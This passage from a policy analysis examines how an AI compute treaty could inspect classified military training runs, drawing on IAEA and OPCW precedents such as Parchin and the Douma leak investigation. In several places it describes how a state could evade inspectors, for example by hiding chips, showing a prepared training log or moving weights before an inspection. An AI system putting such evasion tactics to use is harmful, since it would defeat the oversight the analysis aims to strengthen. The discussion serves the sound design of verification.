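The ministry would want to cover cabinets that hold classified equipment, but a covered cabinet could also hold undeclared chips. Inspectors can check for these by measuring how much power each cabinet draws. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a cabinet drawing only 500 watts can't be training a model on eight of them. The ministry could switch hidden chips off for the visit, so inspectors should also look inside some cabinets. If one of 20 covered cabinets held hidden chips, opening five at random would find it 25% of the time. If four did, the chance of finding at least one would be 72%.

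The training log is more useful to inspectors but riskier to show them. If the software processes 4 million tokens per step, the example run would take 500,000 steps of about five seconds each, and the log would have a line for each step. Inspectors could use the times and chip numbers to check the declared total. But the token counts would reveal the model's size, and a folder named after a class of submarine would reveal its purpose.

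The log also records the model's error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token. A new model has random weights and assigns every token about the same probability, so with 50,000 possible tokens its error starts near ln(50,000), or 10.8. A trained model starts much lower on data similar to its training data, though it may start high on other kinds. The ministry could therefore show inspectors the first few lines of the log, which would give some evidence that the model was new, and cover the last few, which would show how well it worked.

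A live screen is the hardest thing to control, because a single image of the data could reveal the whole project. Chemical inspectors may not operate a plant themselves and have to ask the host's staff to do it. The same rule would stop foreign inspectors from operating the ministry's computers, but they would then see only what its software displayed, which might be a log prepared for the inspection.

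To test the log, inspectors could pick a step at random and have the ministry repeat the training from the nearest saved checkpoint. They would only need to see whether the result matched the record, allowing for small numerical differences. Repeating a hundred steps would take about eight minutes on all 500 chips, and repeating 1% of the run would take seven hours, so a full 84-hour inspection would cover only 12%. Protected computing might eventually do the comparison without anyone watching a screen.

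### More instruments and fewer visitors

The 2025 draft would allow automated checks at sensitive sites in place of some foreign visits, but these checks could reveal as much as an inspector would see, or more. An inspector might see the hall for a few hours, while a camera could record the face of every engineer who worked there during the 29 days. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on-site, so the recordings would not have to leave. A power meter that reported every second might reveal the timing of the training steps. Hourly averages would hide that timing but still show an extra week of training.

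Someone would still have to visit, at least to check that the instruments were in place and that there was no second hall next door. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their declared designs, and Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for hidden rooms in data centres. On a naval base, inspectors might see more secrets on the walk to the hall than inside it. Scher and Thiergart therefore encourage states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. The ministry could put its 500 chips in an ordinary industrial building and bring the recordings there on encrypted disks.

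If these checks don't give the treaty body enough assurance, the draft requires the chips to be switched off. This rule is firmer than "every reasonable effort" because a ministry that stalled would lose training time, but it wouldn't affect a ministry whose model was already finished.

Another way to protect small classified sites is to exempt them from inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest data centre clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets. It cites the American pharmaceutical industry, which lobbied against the biological weapons protocol in the 1990s because it feared losing such secrets. The ministry would welcome a minimum size for inspection, but its 500 chips could reach the draft's ban threshold in 58 days.

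### Parchin

The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons in a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Inspectors had visited other parts of the complex in 2005. When they asked to see this building in early 2012, Iran refused, and satellite images later showed demolition and earth-moving around it.

In July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran and the IAEA made a confidential arrangement for the Parchin site. The Associated Press (AP) reported on a draft on 19 August, according to RFE/RL. The AP was allowed to transcribe the text, which appears in Fox News' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin*. According to an early version of the AP story, quoted in LobeLog's *AP Mangles Parchin Story, Hopes Nobody Notices*, Iran would supply photographs and video "taking into account military concerns", and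 its own technicians would take the samples, with only seven samples coming from inside the building.

Iranian technicians took the samples that September, a few days before the IAEA's Director-General, Yukiya Amano, visited the building on the 20th. Accounts of the inspectors' role differ. Before the sampling, diplomats quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Experts urge release of details of IAEA inspection at Iran site* said the inspectors would be at Parchin, overseeing the work but not standing next to the technicians. An Iranian spokesman said they were not physically present, according to Juneau Empire's *UN agency*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* reports that the inspectors directed the sampling but were not physically present.

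Amano (2015), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, called the arrangement for Iran to take its own samples at Parchin technically sound and consistent with long-established practice. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, knew of no other case in which a country suspected of weapons work had been allowed to do this. SIPRI's *Environmental sampling in Iran* (2016) called host sampling unusual but "by no means technically compromising". But that judgement applied to sampling by technicians with inspectors physically present, and IAEA inspectors apparently were not present at Parchin.

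In its final assessment that December, the IAEA reported two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also found that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation of the building's purpose, and that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification. The Board closed the file the same month. The delay of more than three years probably did more harm than the sampling method. A similar delay would do more harm in an AI inspection, because a ministry could erase its logs in an afternoon, while uranium particles can remain in dust for years.

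After the leak, Amano could not answer his critics by publishing the arrangement, because he had a legal duty to keep it confidential, as with hundreds of similar ones. (The following July, the IAEA had to deny leaking an Iranian document about centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*.) An AI treaty body could avoid some of this trouble by publishing a standard list of managed access measures and keeping secret only which ones it used at each site.

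On 22 June 2026, US Vice President JD Vance said Iran would let inspectors return. The next day, Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to let them into the bombed nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

### Refusing particular inspectors

A state can also accept an inspection but object to the inspector. INFCIRC/153 requires the state's consent to each person the IAEA proposes. Iran barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, weeks after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew its approval of several more who, according to the IAEA, were about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in Iran. The agency had no power to overrule these decisions, though it could protest.

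The Chemical Weapons Convention limits when a state can object to an inspector. A state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector. It may also object later, but the objection takes another 30 days to take effect, and the state can't remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. States can still keep people out in other ways. From 2021, Syria refused a visa to the lead technical expert of the OPCW team checking its declaration, and the planned consultations stalled.

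The OPCW's challenge inspection teams may not include citizens of the accusing or accused state. The 2025 draft has no such rule and relies on American and Chinese inspectors. It lets a state approve the members of a challenge inspection team, but its article on training gives the ministry no right to reject anyone. The ministry could hardly expect to exclude all Chinese inspectors, but it could reasonably ask to exclude a former sonar engineer, who might recognise equipment that a colleague would not.

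### American security exclusions

In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention lets a state manage inspectors' access during a challenge inspection but not refuse the inspection, so using this power to block one would probably put the country in breach.

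The American version of the Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, excludes activities of direct national security significance and the places and information associated with them. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States accepted the protocol voluntarily. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it had argued during the 1996 negotiations that a short list of specific grounds for managed access should be enough.

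A similar exclusion would undermine an AI treaty. Almost any classified run could count as a national security activity, so the ministry could use the exclusion to keep inspectors out of its data centre entirely. If the United States insisted on an exclusion, China would almost certainly want the same.

### The inspection nobody has requested

As far as the public record shows, no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither asked for an inspection.

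A government has several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. Its request must specify the site and explain the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say they have cleared it, and it may retaliate with a request of its own. Supporters of the Convention can argue that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, but the absence of requests can't confirm this, because there might be none even if nobody feared an inspection.

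The 2025 draft would make requests even harder to carry out. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. The draft's council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, though either of the two could keep its own number lower by blocking requests.

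The draft requires access within 24 hours, which is faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention's rules, a ministry with an undeclared hall could have 120 hours between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in. In that time, 500 chips could perform about 8.6×10^22 operations, a sixth of the example run. Copying the finished weights elsewhere would take 11 minutes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. The ministry could still do that within 24 hours, so inspectors would depend on records it had committed to before the dispute.

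### The price in certainty

Defenders of managed access can cite four trial inspections that Britain held at its own military sites before the Convention was finished. According to Greco, Britain concluded that inspectors could work effectively without learning its secrets, even where it stored nuclear weapons. The United States drew a similar conclusion from its inspections with the former Soviet Union. The British trials are better evidence that inspections can protect secrets than that they can detect violations, since Britain presumably wasn't hiding one.

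Critics reply that a cheating host will cover the evidence first. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of classified sites break the rules, and that an unrestricted inspection would catch 90% of them and managed access half. If an inspection found nothing, the chance that the site was cheating would be 0.5% after unrestricted access and 2.6% after managed access. Four managed inspections that found nothing could reduce it to 0.3%, but only if each had an independent chance of finding the violation. A host could defeat all four by covering the same cabinet every time, so inspectors should choose at random which covers to lift.

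How much certainty inspectors lose also depends on what they are checking. Counting chips and reading meters exposes few secrets, so they could check the compute limit almost as well as with full access. They could probably tell a new model from an old one by examining its starting weights and rerunning parts of the training. But a run that used a prohibited technique might otherwise look lawful, and inspectors would have to read the code to detect the technique. If the ministry withheld the code, they could check only the compute limit and the model's origin, and their report would have to state that they had not checked the methods.

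## Investigating a leak

If a newspaper reported that the ministry had trained a model to recognise another navy's submarine, the ministry would want to know who leaked this and would probably suspect the treaty body first. The OPCW has detailed rules for investigating such leaks, which it applied after the Douma leak with mixed results.

### Breaches and violations

Part IX of the OPCW policy defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure of the organisation's information, whatever the intention or consequences. A violation is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates "a clear risk" of such a disclosure, even if no outsider learns anything. An analyst who tells a journalist about the example run commits a breach, while one who leaves the statement of purpose on a train commits a violation, even if a guard returns the envelope unopened.

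The second category is useful because investigators can often prove careless handling when they can't prove who leaked. But the definition of a breach makes no exception for good motives, so an employee who exposes a fraud commits the same offence as one who sells secrets. The Director-General considers motive only later, when assessing how serious the breach was.

### From allegation to report

The Director-General must investigate if any member state alleges a breach. The state should explain in writing, as far as it can, what leaked, when and where it leaked, and what damage it caused. The Director-General must also investigate without a complaint when known facts would lead a reasonable person to believe that someone has broken the rules.

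After a preliminary review, the Director-General may close the case if the evidence, even if true, would not support a finding. Otherwise, investigators collect documents, interview staff in confidence and ask governments how they handled the information. If asked, a government must name the people it gave the information to. That could matter a great deal to the ministry, since many readers of its declaration might work for other governments. But members have to cooperate only "to the extent possible", and the investigators can't search a foreign ministry.

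During the inquiry, the organisation may suspend an employee, stop their pay or cut off their access to files. If a member state seems responsible, the Director-General can only propose measures to the Executive Council.

The Director-General then writes two versions of the report. The accused and the state that complained may read the full version, and any member may ask for one with the secrets removed. If the inquiry finds no breach, the Director-General should clear the accused in the report. An inquiry that lasts longer than three months requires a progress report, which goes to everyone entitled to the full version except the accused.

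An inquiry can also confirm a leak. If the newspaper had only guessed at the sonar model, the submarine's owner would learn from an announcement of the treaty body's investigation that the guess was a good one. The OPCW's rules reduce this danger by requiring the affected state's consent before the Director-General gives the Council any specifics. An AI treaty body could go further and open an inquiry into every published story about a classified run, so that opening one would not indicate whether the story was true.

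### Who pays for a leak

The available penalties depend on who leaked.

| Who leaked | What the OPCW can do |
|---|---|
| A serving employee | Discipline them under the staff rules, or waive their immunity |
| A former employee | Censure them in writing, bar them from future jobs, or withhold benefits such as their savings in the staff provident fund |
| A company or private person | Ask the state with jurisdiction over them to take legal action |
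| A member state | Ask it to explain and to take legal action itself, or raise the matter in the Council |

Staff of international organisations usually have immunity from prosecution for their official work. The OPCW's Director-General may waive it only for a serious breach, after establishing who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. A member state must then bring the case, and each state decides whether its own law applies. If no state has a law against leaking an international body's papers, the leaker can't be prosecuted even after a waiver. If the leaker lives in a country outside the Convention, the Director-General may need the members' authority even to ask that country for help.

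Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. A separate paragraph forbids them to disclose secrets after leaving, with no end date. An AI treaty should put this indefinite duty into the signed agreement too, because the purpose of the example run might stay sensitive for 30 years.

The Annex also exempts the organisation from liability for any breach by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation by states to separate agreements, so the ministry would bear its own loss. There is a case for this rule, since members would pay any damages through their contributions and a hostile government could allege leaks to make money. Compensation would also cover only part of the harm. It might pay for the computing in a replacement run, which would cost about $700,000 for 500 H100s rented for 29 days at an assumed $2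 an hour each, but it would not restore the value of the recordings once the other navy knew they existed.

### The Confidentiality Commission

If the state that complained is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report and consultations fail, it can ask for the Confidentiality Commission to meet. The Commission has 20 seats, four for each of the OPCW's five regional groups. According to the OPCW, members serve in a personal capacity, and can serve no more than three consecutive two-year terms. Those elected for 2023 to 2025 included citizens of China, Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

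The Commission can hear a dispute about a breach that involves a member state and the organisation. It can also hear a confidentiality dispute that the Conference refers to it, or one that two states agree to bring. An employee accused of leaking cannot bring a case there.

The dispute body starts with mediation, normally through a committee of five, one from each region. If mediation fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only if the dispute is between two states and both have consented, so a government that expects to lose can withhold consent. If the members can't reach consensus, two-thirds of them must agree, which is 14 votes when all 20 seats are filled. Seven members can therefore block a decision, but no regional group has enough seats to do so alone.

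The Permanent Court of Arbitration has acted as the Commission's registry since a 1998 agreement. This keeps the paperwork away from the Secretariat, whose employees may be under suspicion.

The Commission appears to have handled only practice cases. The OPCW (2018) reported a simulated exercise at that year's annual meeting, and Melono announced mock conciliation and arbitration for the Commission's 26th meeting, in 2024. Both described the Commission as well equipped to act "if called upon", which suggests that nobody had yet brought it a real dispute, though neither ruled one out.

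### The Douma leak

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in a suspected chemical attack on Douma, a town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed its facilities. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who had done it. Its final report of 1 March 2019 found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas.

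About ten weeks later, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics, published an internal OPCW document on its website. Ian Henderson, an inspector, had studied two gas cylinders found in Douma and judged that someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from the air, which implied that rebels had staged the scene. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) reports that the OPCW suspended Henderson two days after the document appeared, shortly before his contract ended, and escorted him out of its headquarters.

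The OPCW began a formal investigation in July 2019. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, put his deputy in charge and appointed outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people, including former staff and people from outside the organisation, and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two suspects Inspectors A and B, though people inside and outside the organisation already knew who they were.

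Henderson was Inspector A. In July 2018, he contacted companies without permission about an engineering study, and the head of the fact-finding mission told him to stop. He then recruited university professors, who believed that the OPCW had officially engaged them. More than a month later, he got written authorisation from a senior official who didn't know about the earlier order. He promised to give the university only public material, but a forensic analysis of the USB drive he had given the professors found documents and images marked Highly Protected. He also sent them drafts from a personal email account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

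Inspector B was Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of the first draft of the mission's interim report and had left the OPCW in August 2018. The investigators found that after leaving he kept contacting staff to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, which some of them had no need to know. In October 2019, while the inquiry was under way, he presented his case to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks published ten documents over the following weeks.

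Neither man cooperated. Henderson did not answer an invitation to review the draft report at the OPCW's expense, and Whelan set conditions that the organisation rejected. The February 2020 report found that both had committed serious, deliberate breaches, but it could not establish that either had sent the assessment to the website. At least ten people had seen some version of the assessment, counting Henderson, his seven colleagues and the professors. The inquiry led to punishment for mishandling the material but did not identify the source of the leak that had prompted it.

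The OPCW censured both men and barred Whelan from future employment. It also introduced compulsory confidentiality training, with a yearly declaration by each employee, and began comparing its rules with those of six other organisations.

Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In late 2025, it set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process, and it awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. Al-Bab reports that he had originally sought €350,000. The ruling cancelled a penalty that the OPCW had imposed on a former employee more than five years earlier, but it did not settle what had happened in Douma.

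OPCW policy lets the Director-General punish former staff without consulting the disciplinary committee. That saves time, but a penalty imposed without an internal hearing may be harder to defend on appeal. An AI treaty body would be under even more pressure to keep charges vague, since a precise charge might have to reveal classified details, such as that a training run was for sonar. The body could let the accused and a vetted lawyer read the full charge in a locked room, which would be slower but would make the penalty more likely to be upheld.

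### The inspectors' case and the OPCW's reply

Whelan (2026) argues that he tried to report suppressed evidence through the proper channels. He says German military toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death of more than 40 victims, and that the final report omitted their opinion. He says it also omitted that some chlorine compounds in the samples occurred at normal environmental levels. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 and later offered to fly to the Netherlands to meet him. Arias's chief of cabinet would consider a meeting only after seeing another letter. Arias replied in June, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. During the appeal, the OPCW submitted an email that told two employees, on Arias's instructions, not to "engage with this person".

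Whelan's supporters make broader claims. ScheerPost (2026) reports that the OPCW admitted during the case that it had concealed the toxicologists' involvement. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* alleges that the mission excluded everyone who had gone to Douma from work after the interim report. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) cites Henderson's written testimony to the United Nations as evidence of a pressure campaign. These accounts are partisan, and several rely on the two inspectors or unnamed colleagues.

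Arias told member states that the two men were "not whistleblowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The OPCW pointed out that the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months after they stopped working on it, and consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Whelan had also agreed in writing to the published interim report. Al-Bab, which is critical of both inspectors, adds that Whelan's original draft had not ruled out a chemical attack. The OPCW had told Henderson to send his study to a new team responsible for identifying attackers. In 2023, that team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter.

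*OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) objected that the leak inquiry had ignored the substance of the inspectors' complaints. That is true, but the inquiry's task was to find out whether anyone had broken the confidentiality rules. The OPCW needed a separate procedure for scientific dissent, with someone required to answer it.

The OPCW has the better case on the attack itself, because it had evidence the two inspectors had not seen. Its handling of their dissent is harder to defend, especially given the email it submitted to the tribunal. Secrecy made both problems worse. The OPCW kept witnesses and outside experts anonymous to protect them, so the public could not check its answer to the leaked assessment. A treaty body that cleared the ministry's example run would face the same difficulty if an employee leaked a note calling the run illegal, because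 its best reply would rely on files it had promised not to publish.

### When a government leaks

In April 2018, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read publicly from a confidential laboratory report prepared for the OPCW's investigation of the Skripal poisoning. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that BZ, not the nerve agent Britain had identified, had poisoned the Skripals. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratories' work. The OPCW had to disclose more about its own procedures to correct a misleading leak.

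Under OPCW policy, if an inquiry had found Russia responsible, Russia would have had to give details of how it had handled the report and take appropriate legal action. In practice, the government would have been investigating its own foreign minister. The Director-General could have raised the matter in the Council, where Russia had allies, and the Confidentiality Commission could not have imposed a binding ruling without Russia's consent.

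An AI treaty could penalize a government for a leak by restricting the information it receives. If the treaty body established that a state had published details of the example run, it could limit that state to yearly totals for a fixed period. This would work only if the rule applied automatically, since the 2025 draft agreement's council decides by consensus and the offender might be one of its two members. The restriction would also make it harder for the state to check other countries' compliance, so the treaty should still give it a way to raise doubts.

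### If someone leaks the model

A leaked declaration tells a rival about the ministry's work, but leaked weights would let the rival run the model itself. A foreign navy could test recordings of its own submarine on the stolen model, altering the engine noise until the model no longer recognised the vessel. The ministry might not notice that its sonar had become less useful until it had to rely on the sonar.

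Training a replacement would take another 29 days on the same chips, plus any wait for approval, and a new model trained on the same recordings might have the same weaknesses. An AI treaty could offer faster approval for a replacement run after a leak, but the treaty body would first have to confirm that the weights had leaked. Otherwise, a ministry could use this route to get extra training time.

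Code is easier to replace than weights. If the leaked code revealed a sensor's sampling rate, the ministry could eventually change the sensor, but it can't change the recordings in the training data, because they show what it had already collected and perhaps where its microphones were.

A leak could also defeat the moratorium. Suppose the treaty body grants an exemption for a safety evaluation that requires training a model above 10^24 FLOP. If someone published the model's weights, every government and many private groups would have a model that they were forbidden to train. Even a copy of the example run's model would save a thief 5×10^23 FLOP, half the draft's main limit. The treaty should count that earlier computing when anyone trains a stolen model further.

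Investigators might also have to start at the ministry's site, because the weights would stay there. The most likely thief would be one of the ministry's own engineers, an intruder or a visiting inspector. The OPCW policy covers anything its staff observe or its equipment records while carrying out the Convention, so a copy made by an inspector would count as the organisation's information, but one made by an engineer might not. The ministry would have an incentive to blame the inspector.

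Sealed records could help settle the dispute. If the stolen file's hash matched that of a checkpoint the ministry saved on day 20, inspectors who left on day 12 could not have taken the file during their visit. The hash would match only if the file was unaltered, so a thief could defeat this test by changing a single parameter. Investigators would then have to compare the stolen weights with the originals, preferably at the ministry's site.

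The inquiry would also have to move much faster. The OPCW's Douma investigation took about seven months, and its rules require no progress report for the first three, but an 80-gigabyte file can be copied in minutes. An AI treaty should name officials in each member state who can act on the first day, for instance by ordering websites to remove the file. They probably would not recover every copy, but they might limit the file's spread.

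### An employee who thinks the run was misdeclared

Secrecy rules also restrict an employee who wants to report cheating. Suppose an analyst at the treaty body reads the inspectors' form for the example run. The ministry has declared a new model, which should have a starting error of about 10.8, but the form lists 3.0. She concludes that the ministry trained an old model further and exceeded the post-training ceiling.

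The analyst's supervisor disagrees with her. The ministry has explained that its software crashed early in the run and that the log the inspectors saw begins after the restart. The supervisor finds this convincing and closes the file. The analyst may be right, or her supervisor may have seen an earlier log that she is not cleared to read. Under need-to-know rules, a dissenter probably has incomplete evidence and will find it hard to learn what she is missing.

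Under rules copied from the OPCW, a staff member of the treaty body could not take a concern to a member government. The OPCW's Annex forbids staff to tell any state, organisation or person outside the Secretariat what they have learned about a member through their work. But Article X of the 2025 draft agreement protects people who report violations to the coalition of states that would join it. A treaty with both rules could therefore forbid a report and also protect the person who made it. Negotiators would need to specify that the protection takes priority and exactly who may receive such a report.

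Reporting to a national government would be awkward. If the ministry were American and the analyst Chinese, a letter from her to the Chinese council member would look like spying even if it were accurate. She could instead write to a review panel of three people from other countries, independent of her supervisor and the Director-General. States would need the panel members' names in advance, because the OPCW's 30 days' notice for new readers would otherwise delay the case by a month. At the assumed 0.1% a year per reader, the panel would add about 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk of a leak, a small increase that is worth accepting for a second look at a possible violation.

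Her report would need only the run's file number, its starting error and the claim that the model was new, not the site, dates or purpose. The panel could then ask the ministry to open the sealed record of the run's starting weights and rerun the first stretch of training. If the weights were random and the rerun reached the checkpoint from which the software restarted, the crash story would be credible. If the record was missing or contained an old model, the panel would have grounds for an inspection.

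The panel should answer the analyst in writing by a deadline, perhaps 14 days. Whelan waited about three months for a reply that, by his account, addressed none of his concerns. If the panel rejected her objection, she could attach a short dissent to the verdict for the council to read. Governments would sometimes exploit these dissents. In April 2019, Russia sent the OPCW criticisms of its Douma report that closely resembled Henderson's, before his assessment became public. But a later leak would be less damaging if the council already had the dissent and the panel's answer to it.

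If she went to a newspaper instead, Article X would probably not protect her, since it covers reports to the coalition. One could argue for allowing this as a last resort, because the treaty body's leaders might be hiding the violation themselves. But she might be wrong, and nobody could take back what she had published. If the deadline passed without an answer, a treaty could let her notify all members that the run with a given file number had an unresolved objection. This would put pressure on the treaty body without revealing anything about sonar. Protection from dismissal should depend on whether she had reasonable grounds for her belief, not on whether it proved correct.

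An engineer at the ministry would know much more than the analyst about where the weights came from, but would face prosecution under national secrecy law. Article X would help only if the ministry's country had changed that law to permit reports to the coalition. Even then, the ministry might guess who had made the report, because few people would have seen the starting weights. The treaty body could partly protect the engineer by asking to open the same records for several runs at once, so that the request did not reveal that anyone had reported this one.
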